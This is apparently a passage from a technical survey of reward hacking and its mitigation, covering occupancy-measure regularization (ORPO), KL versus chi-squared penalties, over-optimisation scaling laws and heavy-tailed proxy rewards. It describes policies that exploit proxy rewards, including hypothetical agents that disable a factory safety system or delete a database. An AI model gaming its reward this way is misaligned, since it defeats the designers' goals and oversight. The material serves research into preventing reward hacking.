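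Results depended heavily on r. Liu and colleagues trained Max-Min with nine values, from 0.1 to 0.9, in every task, and list the results for all but the language model. Max-Min's true return beat the base policy's in only 13 of the 36 listed combinations. ORPO, with its penalty weights converted from the same values of r, did so in 15. (The conversion confined ORPO to a narrow range of weights, which suited it badly in the tomato task. There it scored below 1 throughout, compared with 9.10 at its usual setting.)

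In the traffic task, the policy trained at r = 0.1 had a true return of −1,428, well below the base policy's, and a worst-case score of −34,300. A small r should have been the cautious choice, since at 0.1 the Max-Min objective penalises departures from the base policy about three times as heavily, relative to the proxy gain, as at 0.3. The poor result again points to optimisation or estimation error. The theorem's protection depends on how well the training algorithm can measure and limit chi-squared.

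In a second test, on the traffic and pandemic tasks, Liu and colleagues drew 1,000 random rewards at each of several correlations with the proxy. Each reward was a weighted sum of the features in the true reward. Over a wide range of correlations, Max-Min had the highest average return and the least variation. This is better evidence that Max-Min is robust than a test on a single worst reward, though it covers only rewards built from those few features.

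They also gave the method more information, much as a designer could rule out the absurd value of 17.5 for C. They required the true reward to be a weighted sum of known features, with no negative weights. For traffic, the features were speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. The worst case over this smaller set of rewards was positive, at 0.20 for traffic and 0.65 for the pandemic.

But the true traffic reward depends on commute time instead of speed, and the true pandemic reward includes political cost, which the proxy omits. When Liu and colleagues recomputed the worst case with the true rewards' features, the scores fell to −0.12 and −0.17. The earlier positive scores guaranteed improvement only for rewards built from the features the designers had listed, and the true rewards include features that weren't on that list.

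## Limiting actions is weaker than limiting the states visited

The chi-squared bound limits changes in the occupancy measure, which depends on both the states a policy visits and the actions it takes there. Most training methods instead penalise the difference between the new policy's action probabilities and the base policy's, averaged over the states the new policy visits during the run.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization*, argue that this average can miss the changes that matter most. Their example is a car on a coastal road next to a cliff. A slightly higher chance of one sharp turn hardly alters the average difference in actions, but that turn sends the car over the cliff, and it stays at the bottom. Large changes in actions can also be harmless, for instance if the car reaches the same place by a different route.

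### Where the two limits coincide

If a chatbot's whole reply counts as one action, the occupancy of a prompt and reply is the probability of the prompt times the probability of the reply given that prompt. The prompt's probability is the same under both policies, so it cancels when one divides the new occupancy by the old. Any f-divergence therefore has the same value for occupancy as for actions averaged over prompts. (An f-divergence is the average under the base distribution of some convex function f of the ratio p/q, with f(1) = 0. KL, chi-squared and total variation are all examples.)

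The agreement still holds for KL if each token counts as an action. The state is then the text so far, which only one sequence of tokens can produce. The log-probability of reaching it is a sum over tokens, so the KL between the occupancy measures is the expected discounted sum of the per-token KLs.

Chi-squared compounds across tokens instead of adding up. If every token has a chi-squared of 0.01, whatever came before it, the values for a 500-token reply sum to 5, but the chi-squared for the whole reply is 1.01⁵⁰⁰ − 1, or about 144.

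### Theorem A.5 and its counterexample

Over many steps, the two limits can differ greatly. Theorem A.5 of Laidlaw and colleagues considers objectives of the form

proxy gain − g(average f-divergence between action probabilities per step)

where g is any increasing function with g(0) = 0. For every such penalty and every correlation r between 0 and 1, there is an environment where some policy scores above zero but has a lower true return than the base policy. The base policy itself scores exactly zero, so the objective prefers the harmful policy.

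The proof uses an environment with four states. The example here sets r = 0.5 and γ = 0.99. Suppose the agent supervises a factory. Some factories run well or badly regardless of what the agent does. Others have a safety system that slows production, and the agent can switch this system off permanently.

| State | True reward | Proxy reward | Occupancy, base policy | Occupancy, new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
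| Runs well regardless | 1 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Runs badly regardless | −1 | −1 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Safety system on | 1 | −1 | 0.125 | 0.083 |
| Safety system off | −1 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.167 |

The base policy switches the system off with probability 1% per step, and the new policy with probability 2%. Under the base policy, both rewards have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They agree on three quarters of that policy's state visits and disagree on the rest, so their correlation is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

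The new policy raises the proxy return by 0.083 and lowers the true return by the same amount. Yet its action probabilities differ from the base policy's in only one state, where the KL divergence is 0.0039. The new policy spends 8.3% of its discounted time in that state, so the average KL is about 0.0003.

A KL penalty with a weight above 254 would outweigh the proxy gain. But in the same construction with γ = 0.9999 and switching probabilities of 0.01% and 0.02%, the weight would have to exceed about 26,000. The gain and the loss are still 0.083, because the longer horizon makes up for the smaller change per step. Any penalty that shrinks to zero as the change in actions does is too small to outweigh the proxy gain for some γ close enough to 1.

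The theorem's proof does not rely on the scale of the rewards. If it did, the theorem would be trivial, since multiplying the proxy by a large enough constant overwhelms any fixed penalty, including one on occupancy. Both rewards have standard deviation 1 in all the proof's examples, so setting the penalty's weight from r and the proxy's standard deviation, as the chi-squared theorem does, would not help. If a designer put the average chi-squared between action probabilities, 0.0008, into that theorem's formula, the formula would give a "guaranteed" gain of 0.116 for a policy that actually loses 0.083.

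With the chi-squared between the states visited, which is 0.028, the bound is

(1/0.5) × (0.083 − √(0.75 × 0.028)) ≈ −0.12

This is negative, so it gives no false assurance. The sharper bound from Liu and colleagues is −0.083, exactly the actual loss.

### Averages and sums

The counterexample depends on averaging the divergence over steps. If a designer adds up the discounted KLs instead, the total is 0.033, a hundred times the average, and it doesn't vanish as γ approaches 1. The KL between occupancy measures never exceeds this sum, so Pinsker's inequality and the largest-gap bound together give

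true gain ≥ proxy gain − M · √(summed KL/2)

where M is the range of the proxy's errors. Here M is 4 and the bound is −0.43. A limit on actions can therefore support a guarantee if it accounts for the length of the run, but this one is much looser than the −0.12 above. Laidlaw and colleagues make a similar point about total variation. To guarantee the same thing as a limit on occupancy, a limit on actions has to be 1/(1 − γ) times tighter, or 100 times at γ = 0.99. They think this leaves too little room for useful improvement.

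The guarantee requires a penalty based on the square root of the chi-squared divergence between occupancy measures, with the weight that the theorem prescribes. A KL penalty on occupancy may not be enough. In the factory example, the KL divergence between the two occupancy measures is only 0.014, so the harmful policy would also score higher under a KL penalty on occupancy with a weight of 1.

### Agents that use tools

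*From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) describes a typical tool-using agent. At each turn, a language model writes an action, such as a block of code, and the environment returns an observation, such as the code's output. At the end, tests of the environment's state determine a reward of 0 or 1. The observations enter the model's context, but the model doesn't generate them, so a KL penalty on its tokens has no term for them.

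That omission is harmless if "state" means the full transcript, because the probabilities of the tools' responses cancel, just as the prompt's did, and the KL between transcripts is still the sum of the KLs at each action. But the true reward usually depends on files, databases or accounts, and many transcripts can leave these in the same condition. For example, running the same commands in a different order may change the transcript's probability a lot without changing the files.

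The opposite case, where a harmful change produces only a small average KL, is more dangerous. Suppose an agent writes 10,000 tokens per run and has one opportunity per run to delete a database. If training raises the probability of deletion from 1% to 50%, the KL at that decision is about 1.6, which averages to only 0.00016 per token over the run. Summing the KL instead of averaging it would show the change more clearly, but harmless changes in wording over 10,000 tokens could easily add up to more than 1.6.

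*Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes changes in the next token from changes in which partial texts the model reaches within a turn. The usual ratio of new to old token probabilities corrects only for the first. *TeamTR* (2026), on teams of language models, converts a cap on the average KL per token into a bound on the shift in occupancy. Both are trust-region results, so they cover only the reward being trained on.

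### How ORPO estimates occupancy

A designer can read action probabilities directly from the two policies, but nobody can list every state that a complex simulator might reach. ORPO, the training method of Laidlaw and colleagues, estimates the ratio p/q with a second neural network, called a discriminator. Each round of training has five steps:

1. Run the current policy and the base policy to collect equal numbers of runs from each.
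2. Train the discriminator to tell which policy produced each state-action pair. For a pair with frequencies p and q, the ideal probability of "new policy" is p/(p + q). The network outputs the log-odds d, which are then log(p/q), so e^d estimates the ratio.
3. Estimate χ² as the average of e^d − 1 over the current policy's visits.
4. Replace the proxy reward with the adjusted reward, R̃ − (λ/√χ²) · (e^d − 1).
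5. Update the policy on this adjusted reward with PPO, then repeat.

For a KL penalty on occupancy, the adjusted reward is R̃ − λd.

Two adjustments keep training stable but weaken the link to the theorem. ORPO caps the size of the discriminator's term in the reward, because training runs crashed with numerical errors without a cap. In theory, the penalty for visiting states that the base policy never visits should be infinite. ORPO also discards the highest and lowest 1% of values when it estimates χ². If a policy takes a very unusual action on fewer than 1% of its steps, that action can drop out of the estimate, although such actions may account for most of the true χ².

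Laidlaw and colleagues checked the discriminator in the glucose task and found it a good approximation there, unlike the undertrained one in the traffic task. They found no visits to unfamiliar state-action pairs in the pandemic and glucose tasks, but caution that the discriminator may have missed rare ones. Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the error in the estimated ratio shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving it takes sixteen times as much data.

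### Results in five tasks

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in the five tasks described earlier, using a range of weights and five random seeds per weight. The table gives the median true return at the best weight for each penalty. "Occupancy" here covers both states and actions.

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL, actions | Chi-squared, actions | KL, occupancy | Chi-squared, occupancy |
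|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.6 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.5 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 7.32 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as actions | same as actions |

(Liu and colleagues' later runs had different base scores, so their results aren't directly comparable.)

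The glucose task shows the clearest benefit from limiting occupancy. Action penalties did not beat the base policy there at any weight, while chi-squared on occupancy achieved about 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward. Replacing KL with chi-squared made little difference, so the gain came from applying the penalty to occupancy. In the traffic task, action penalties already did well. In the pandemic task, even chi-squared on occupancy achieved only about 11% of the improvement from training on the true reward. Penalising only the states visited worked better there, with a median of −10.24 using KL.

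For the language model, limiting actions is equivalent to limiting occupancy, so only the type of divergence could matter. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the median win rate against the base policy was slightly higher with chi-squared divergence (52.8%) than with KL (51.5%).

Stopping training early was usually worse than using an occupancy penalty, even when Laidlaw and colleagues picked the stopping point with the highest true return. The exception was the pandemic task, where early stopping reached a true return of −9.18.

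### Choosing the weight without the true reward

The scores in the table are optimistic because Laidlaw and colleagues chose each weight by its true return. A real designer doesn't know the true return, and Liu and colleagues call this selection method infeasible in practice.

The theorem sets the penalty weight to σ̃√(1 − r²), where σ̃ is the proxy's standard deviation and r is the correlation. In the traffic, glucose and tomato tasks, the best weight for the chi-squared penalty on occupancy was 0.2σ̃, which corresponds to r = 0.98. In the pandemic task it was 0.02σ̃, which corresponds to r = 0.9998. If the actual correlations were lower, the best policies came from weaker penalties than the theorem requires.

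A fairer comparison fixes the weight in advance, such as at 0.5σ̃, which suits a correlation of 0.87. At that weight, chi-squared on occupancy still beat the base policy in three of the four simulators and was slightly worse in the pandemic task (−12.34 against −12.26). Chi-squared on actions did a little better than chi-squared on occupancy in the traffic and pandemic tasks but much worse in the other two, scoring −85.6 thousand in the glucose task against −50.9 thousand for occupancy.

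With the weight doubled, the occupancy method's glucose score fell to −113.3 thousand, far below the base policy's. A larger weight should have kept the learned policy closer to the base policy, so the drop suggests that estimation or optimisation failed.

Laidlaw and colleagues also tried choosing the weight without access to the true reward, by picking the one at which the divergence falls most sharply compared with the next smaller weight. With KL on occupancy, this rule beat the base policy in the traffic, pandemic and tomato simulators but did much worse than the base policy in the glucose simulator, at −181.7 thousand. With KL on actions, it did worse than the base policy in all four.

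Laidlaw and colleagues compared the distances in a way that doesn't depend on the choice of weight. They split their training runs into segments and measured how often a segment with reward hacking showed a larger distance than a segment without it. Across the four simulators, this happened 94% to 100% of the time for KL on occupancy and 79% to 98% of the time for KL on actions. This is good evidence that occupancy is the better warning sign, at least in these tasks.

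### Whether a suitable weight exists

A penalty on occupancy can still block good policies. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) tested in four gridworlds whether any penalty weight made the penalised objective rank a policy trained on the true reward above both the base policy and a policy that hacked the proxy. The weight must be large enough to cancel the hacking policy's extra proxy return, but small enough not to cancel the good policy's gain over the base. If the good policy is about as far from the base as the hacking policy is, there may be no such weight.

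With the square root of chi-squared, a suitable weight existed for 60%, 40%, 30% and 0% of seeds in the four environments when policies usually took their highest-rated action. With a softer rule for choosing actions, a suitable weight existed for every seed in one environment and for none in the other three.

These results are limited evidence against ORPO because the researchers didn't train with the penalty. They only compared three finished policies, and a fourth policy with a modest, safe improvement might have scored higher than all three. But the results show that a penalty strong enough to stop hacking may also rule out the best policy, even when the penalty measures occupancy.

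For single replies from a language model, limiting occupancy instead of actions can't help, and the KL penalty sometimes fails too. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model against an AI judge with KL weights from 0.001 to 0.1. Evaluation by a stronger judge showed similar reward hacking at every weight and with no KL penalty.

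Occupancy penalties seem to be untested on language agents that work over many steps. Tests on these agents have so far mostly focused on other approaches. For example, *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measures exploits in tasks such as data processing and file reconstruction, and evaluates environment hardening as a defence. To apply ORPO to such agents, designers would have to decide which files, accounts and services count as part of the state, then collect enough runs of the base policy to train a discriminator to recognise their normal use.

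## KL limits and rare extreme rewards

For single replies from a language model, designers only have to choose which divergence to limit, and most choose KL. KL depends on the logarithm of how much more likely an output becomes, so making an almost impossible output merely rare adds little to it. If the proxy gives such outputs enormous scores, a policy can gain a lot of proxy reward while KL stays very small.

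### The objective and its solution

Training from human feedback usually tries to maximise

J(p, R̃) − β · KL(p, q)

where p and q are the new and base policies' distributions over replies, and β sets the strength of the penalty. As mentioned earlier, the best policy is the base policy reweighted by the exponential of the proxy reward. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, include a short proof. One version goes as follows.

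1. Let Z be the base policy's average of e^(R̃/β), and let p*(x) = q(x) · e^(R̃(x)/β) / Z.
2. Taking logarithms gives R̃(x) = β log(p*(x)/q(x)) + β log Z.
3. Substituting this for R̃ turns the objective into β log Z − β · KL(p, p*).
4. The first term is the same for every policy, and the KL divergence is zero only when p = p*. So p* is the only maximum.

If one reply scores 4 points more than another, this policy multiplies its odds against the other by e⁴, or about 55, at β = 1, and by about 3,000 at β = 0.5.

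The proof works only if Z is finite. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, Z is infinite for every β, and the objective has no maximum, however large the penalty is.

### Over-optimisation curves

The standard measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human judgements were too expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the gold model's preference labels, then optimised language models against each proxy and recorded the gold score.

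The gold score first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b for constants fitted to each case, the curves were close to

best-of-n: d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b). Gao and colleagues chose the curve's formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it later predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

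Two findings from Gao and colleagues count against KL as a safety limit. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach a similar gold score, so a safe distance for one method is a poor guide to a safe distance for the other. Adding a KL penalty also did not improve the gold score at any given distance. It only made training settle earlier, much like stopping early, though they warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

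Later work has mostly confirmed the rise and fall. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes it as consistent across training methods and model sizes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in methods that learn from pairs of answers without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula also fit these methods, but a quadratic in d fit about as well, so the exact formula remains uncertain.

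The curve may also turn more than once. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that under best-of-n the expected true reward either moves in one direction or has a single turning point, assuming only that the true reward is bounded, but that assumption isn't enough. Suppose four answers, in order of rising proxy score, have true rewards of 0, 1, 0 and 1 and base probabilities of about 0.99, 0.01, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. The expected true reward is then about 0.99 at n = 1,000, almost 0 at a million and almost 1 at ten billion.

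*Whether or Where?* (2026) separates whether the true return under best-of-n eventually falls from how large n must be before it does. The first depends on how the true reward behaves among the very highest proxy scores, and the second on the correlation between the two rewards. A proxy can therefore look good on average and still fail at large n. The paper suggests using half of a task's data to estimate the true reward's behavior at these top scores and choose a cap on n, and the other half to check the cap.

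The newest revision adds the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model replies as having independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL budget K, the true gain is at most

σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of all possible replies that are relevant to a given prompt. Beyond a budget of about log(pM), extra KL can't buy more true reward, because the data contain too little information about which replies are good.

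In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the peak gold score grew roughly with √log M, which increased by only 40% as M rose from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well. The result helps designers choose a KL budget, but the theorem doesn't explain why the true score falls. In its main construction, the proxy is the expected true reward given the data, so optimising it never lowers the true return on average. The theorem also assumes normally distributed rewards, which rules out heavy tails.

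### Unlimited proxy reward for almost no KL

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, then for any target mean proxy reward, however high, and any limit on KL divergence from the base policy, however small, some policy reaches the target within the limit. The proxy is heavy-tailed if it is the sum of a light-tailed true reward and a heavy-tailed error.

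Suppose the base policy's proxy reward exceeds t with probability t⁻³, for every t above 1. A reward above a million then has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Let a new policy raise this to 0.00001, keeping the relative probabilities of the outputs on each side of the threshold. Each output above the threshold scores at least a million, so the average proxy reward rises by at least 10, or by about 15 for this exact distribution. The KL cost is about

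0.00001 × log(10¹³) − 0.00001 ≈ 0.0003

Even with β = 1,000, the penalty is only 0.3. The chi-squared divergence, on the other hand, is about (10⁻⁵)²/10⁻¹⁸, or 100 million. Raising the threshold makes the trick cheaper in KL and more expensive in chi-squared:

| Threshold | New probability of exceeding it | Proxy gain | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 15 | 0.15 | 100 thousand |
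| 1 million | 10⁻⁵ | 15 | 0.0003 | 100 million |
| 1 billion | 10⁻⁸ | 15 | 0.0000004 | 100 billion |

If the new probability is t^(−0.8) instead of 10/t, the proxy gain grows without limit while the KL still shrinks to zero.

Such a policy gains essentially no true reward. In the middle row, it behaves like the base policy on all but one run in 100,000. If true rewards lie between −10 and 1, its true return differs from the base policy's by at most 0.00011. "Catastrophic" here means that an enormous proxy gain brings essentially no true gain, and the policy need not be harmful.

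Kwa and colleagues think the outcome could still be bad if designers allow a moderate amount of KL. In their toy model, an agent can adjust the quality of its ordinary replies, how often it exploits the proxy, and how extreme each exploit is. Once exploits account for most of the proxy reward, the agent loses little reward by lowering the quality of its ordinary replies, and it can use the KL this frees to exploit the proxy more.

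The theorem shows that these policies exist, but training may not find them. No training run will directly sample a reply with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, although it could reach one gradually through less extreme exploits. KL limits on occupancy, which measure visits instead of actions, have the same weakness.

### When a KL penalty does work

Kwa and colleagues also prove a positive result for a proxy that equals the true reward plus an error. If the true reward and the error are independent and light-tailed, the true reward has no upper limit, and the proxy has a continuous distribution, then the true return of the best penalised policy grows without limit as β shrinks towards zero.

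The theorem's own wording leaves out independence, but the paper's discussion lists it as a premise, and a counterexample in a footnote shows that something like it is necessary. Let the true reward be normal with mean 0 and variance 1. When it lies between −1 and 1, the error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4, and otherwise there is no error. This proxy is right on average at every level of true reward, and its correlation with the true reward is about 0.52. But the highest proxy scores come almost entirely from errors on mediocre outputs, so strong optimisation brings the average true reward to 1 and no further. (The paper gives this limit as 0, but among the mediocre outputs the highest proxy scores favour those with a true reward near 1.)

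It is doubtful that error is independent of true reward in practice, because the features that fool a reward model often make a reply worse. In the three-action example, the only error is on the harmful fabrication, and the correlation between error and true reward is −0.55. Gao's curves also suggest dependence. The gold score eventually fell, whereas light-tailed, independent error would have let it keep rising. Kwa and colleagues think dependence is the likely reason, though they acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors.

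### Tests for heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of heavy tails in two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normal, except that Starling's scores on random tokens were consistent with either light or heavy tails.

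They also searched for the input that Starling would score highest. The best one they found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL of 13.35 nats and a proxy gain of about 0.019. The paper reports a gain of 0.02571, which doesn't follow from its own figures. For the same KL, best-of-n could choose among about 1.7 million samples, so this exploit is a very inefficient way to raise the proxy reward.

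These tests would probably have revealed a smooth heavy tail. With a t⁻³ tail, the largest of 30,000 scores would typically be around 30, compared with a median of about 1.3. But random samples would almost certainly miss a few isolated exploits, and the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible inputs.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, trained a model to attack a newer reward model with 8 billion parameters. Under a KL penalty, the scores developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution's. The attacked model's score kept rising while a second reward model's score rose and then fell. The attack passed the reply's tokens to the reward model without the prompt, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary training, but it suggests that optimisation can produce extreme scores that don't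 appear in ordinary samples.

### Bounding or correcting the reward

A bounded reward can't be heavy-tailed, so bounding the proxy reward prevents unlimited proxy gains. Bounding also limits how far a KL-penalised policy can move from the reference policy. If the rewards span a range W and the penalty has weight β, the optimal policy makes no output more than e^(W/β) times as likely as it was under the reference policy. For W = 1, this limit is 2.7 at β = 1 but about 72 billion at β = 0.04, so the bound gives little protection when the penalty is weak.

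*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the score of a reference answer from the proxy score, then applies a sigmoid, a function that maps any number to between 0 and 1. The result is the reward model's estimate of the chance that a person would prefer the new answer to the reference. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 also reduced reward hacking, but the sigmoid gave a higher win rate at a similar proxy score. With several ways of reshaping the reward, win rates fell once the estimated chance passed about 0.8. The sigmoid weakens the incentive to pick a bad answer but doesn't correct the reward model's error, because it never changes which answer scores highest.

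Bounding the reward can also introduce errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose true reward is profit, which is heavy-tailed. An agent trained on clipped profits receives the same penalty for every loss beyond the clipping limit, however large.

Another approach restricts training to replies like those in the reward model's training data. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, estimate which tokens could occur at each point in that data, and assign the lowest possible value to all others. The proxy agreed with a gold model on 75.9% of comparisons involving replies made only of supported tokens, and on 58.1% of the rest. They prove that their idealised method improves the policy at every step until it reaches the best supported one. As with trust regions, this guarantee concerns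 the reward used in training, and a policy could still exploit a proxy that is wrong on about a quarter of supported comparisons. A language model gives almost every token some probability, so a practical version needs a cut-off, which may still permit a rare exploit.

Designers can instead make the reward model score unfamiliar replies pessimistically. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a KL penalty greatly improved policies trained on an ordinary proxy but worsened those trained on a pessimistic one. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* steers training towards policies where small changes to the parameters barely affect the objective, because the reward model tends to be more accurate for such policies. The method beat a KL penalty in tests with human-feedback rewards, rule-based mathematics rewards and AI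 judges.

Expert labels can also correct the proxy, if designers choose the right outputs to label. Dandapanthula and colleagues consider a model with one good output and many bad ones that the proxy overrates. If there are 1,000 bad outputs with a combined probability of 0.001 under the base policy, their theorem implies that 1.8 million labels on the base policy's outputs would probably leave enough errors for strong optimisation to exploit. About 20,000 labels would probably be enough to find every error if the designers sampled outputs that optimisation could make common. These figures assume that each label corrects only one output. A real reward model would generalise from its labels, so the gap between the two label counts could be much smaller.

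### Replacing KL with chi-squared

Policies 1 and 2 in the three-action example have the same proxy gain, so the penalty alone decides which of them scores higher.

| | KL | Chi-squared | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Policy 2 | 0.38 | 10.02 | −1.00 |

A KL penalty ranks Policy 2 above Policy 1 at every β, but a chi-squared penalty ranks Policy 1 higher. The rankings differ because Policy 2 makes C 101 times as likely, which adds 0.47 to its KL divergence but 10 to its chi-squared divergence.

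The same difference appears in the policies that maximise each penalised objective. Here the penalty is a coefficient times either KL or chi-squared:

| Coefficient | KL: probability of C | KL: true return | Chi-squared: probability of C | Chi-squared: true return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.074 | −0.06 | 0.003 | 0.59 |
| 0.1 | 1.000 | −10.00 | 0.022 | 0.76 |
| 0.01 | 1.000 | −10.00 | 0.202 | −1.22 |

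The base policy's true return is 0.49. Chi-squared regularization exceeds this at the two larger coefficients, but neither divergence does when the coefficient is small enough. The largest possible increase in an output's probability grows exponentially in the inverse of the coefficient under KL regularization, but only linearly under chi-squared.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) turn this into a training method called chi-squared preference optimisation in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. It modifies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. Under a KL penalty, the best policy has p/q proportional to e^(R̃/β), so DPO uses β log(p/q) as the reward, up to a constant for each prompt. The new method replaces log(p/q) with p/q + log(p/q), which corresponds to penalising chi-squared and KL together.

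Their guarantee compares the trained policy with any other policy whose chi-squared divergence from the base is χ². With n pairs of answers and a suitable coefficient, the trained policy's true return falls short of the other's by at most roughly

√( (1 + χ²) · log(number of candidate policies) / n )

times a constant that depends on the range of rewards. The proof relies on a Cauchy-Schwarz argument like the one behind the correlation bound. Taking the base policy as the comparison gives χ² = 0, so with enough data the trained policy can't be much worse than the base.

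The theorem assumes that the pairs come from the base policy and that people choose between them according to a standard statistical model based on the true reward. It also assumes that the candidate policies include the best penalised one and have implied rewards within a fixed range. The constant grows exponentially with the range of the true reward. For rewards between 0 and 5, one factor is about 22,000, so a useful guarantee could require an enormous amount of data. In Laidlaw and colleagues' language-model experiment, chi-squared was only slightly better than KL.

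Zhang and colleagues study a related family, the Rényi divergences. The order-2 divergence equals log(1 + χ²), so limiting it is the same as limiting chi-squared. They prove that a Rényi limit keeps the proxy gain finite for many heavy-tailed rewards, though their theorem doesn't cover power laws such as t⁻³. In experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards, the gold score rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty but levelled off under Rényi penalties. All the penalties had the same coefficient, and these Rényi divergences are at least as large as KL, so part of the benefit may come from a stronger penalty.

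In the t⁻³ example, a chi-squared limit still bounds the proxy gain. The gain is at most the proxy's standard deviation times √χ², so a limit of 1 allows a gain of at most 0.87. But if the tail probability is t^(−1.5), the standard deviation is infinite and a chi-squared limit fails just as a KL limit does. A policy that raises the chance of exceeding t to 10/t then has a chi-squared divergence of about 100/√t, which shrinks to zero as t grows, while the proxy gain stays near 30.

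A chi-squared limit also prevents large increases in rare good behaviour. Suppose the base policy solves a hard problem once in a million attempts. Raising its success rate to one half requires a KL divergence of about 6.2 but a chi-squared divergence of about 250,000, so a chi-squared limit tight enough to block rare exploits would block this improvement too. Such a limit is therefore most useful when the base policy is already capable and training only has to make fairly common good behaviour more common.

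## When the trusted reward or policy is itself an estimate

The guarantees so far assume that the trusted reward is the true one and that the designers really trust the base policy. For language models, neither assumption usually holds exactly. Designers tend to judge the models by human raters or a larger reward model, both of which make mistakes, and the base policy is a network that learned to imitate human writing. A proxy close to such a reward, or an agent close to such a policy, can still be far from what the designers want.

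### How errors in two rewards add up

Suppose the proxy differs from the trusted reward by at most g₁ in any state and action, and the trusted reward differs from the true one by at most g₂. The proxy then differs from the true reward by at most g₁ + g₂, and the regret from maximising it is at most 2(g₁ + g₂)/(1 − γ). Projected angles can also add. If the proxy is 30 degrees from the trusted reward, and the trusted reward is 30 degrees from the true one, the proxy may be up to 60 degrees from the true reward, so Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule has to use 60.

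A correlation is also the cosine of an angle, with states and actions weighted by how often the base policy visits them. If the proxy has correlation a with the trusted reward, and the trusted reward has correlation b with the true one, adding the two angles gives

correlation of proxy and true reward ≥ ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

| Proxy and trusted reward | Trusted and true reward | Guaranteed for proxy and true reward |
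|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.28 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.02 |

The proxy is guaranteed to correlate positively with the true reward only if a² + b² exceeds 1, where a is the proxy's correlation with the trusted reward and b is the trusted reward's correlation with the true reward. Each further approximation weakens the guarantee. Suppose designers fit a small reward model to a larger one, and the larger one to raters who only approximate the true reward. If each of the three correlations is 0.9, the small model's correlation with the true reward is guaranteed only to be at least 0.22.

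The worst case occurs when the proxy further overrates whatever the trusted reward already overrates. If their errors are uncorrelated, the proxy's correlation with the true reward is ab, or 0.81 when a and b are both 0.9. However, designers can't check whether the errors are uncorrelated without the true reward.

In the three-action example, suppose the trusted reward comes from a panel of experts who don't notice that C is harmful and score it 0, the same as a refusal. The proxy correlates at 0.95 with the panel's scores, which correlate at 0.85 with the true reward. The formula gives 0.65, which is exactly the proxy's correlation with the true reward. Designers who treated the panel's scores as the true reward would put r = 0.95 into the chi-squared theorem and get a penalty weight of 0.158 instead of 0.395. The resulting policy chooses C on 4.4% of runs. The theorem guarantees a gain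 of at least 0.41 in the panel's scores, and the policy gains 0.46 in those scores but only 0.03 in the true reward.

### Low average error and high regret

Developers train reward models on data and usually judge them by their average error on similar data. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Lukas summarises a worst-case analysis, done with several co-authors, of when a low average error ensures low regret. They call a data distribution safe, for given limits on average error and regret, if maximising any reward model within the error limit gives a policy with regret below the regret limit, and unsafe if even one such model does not.

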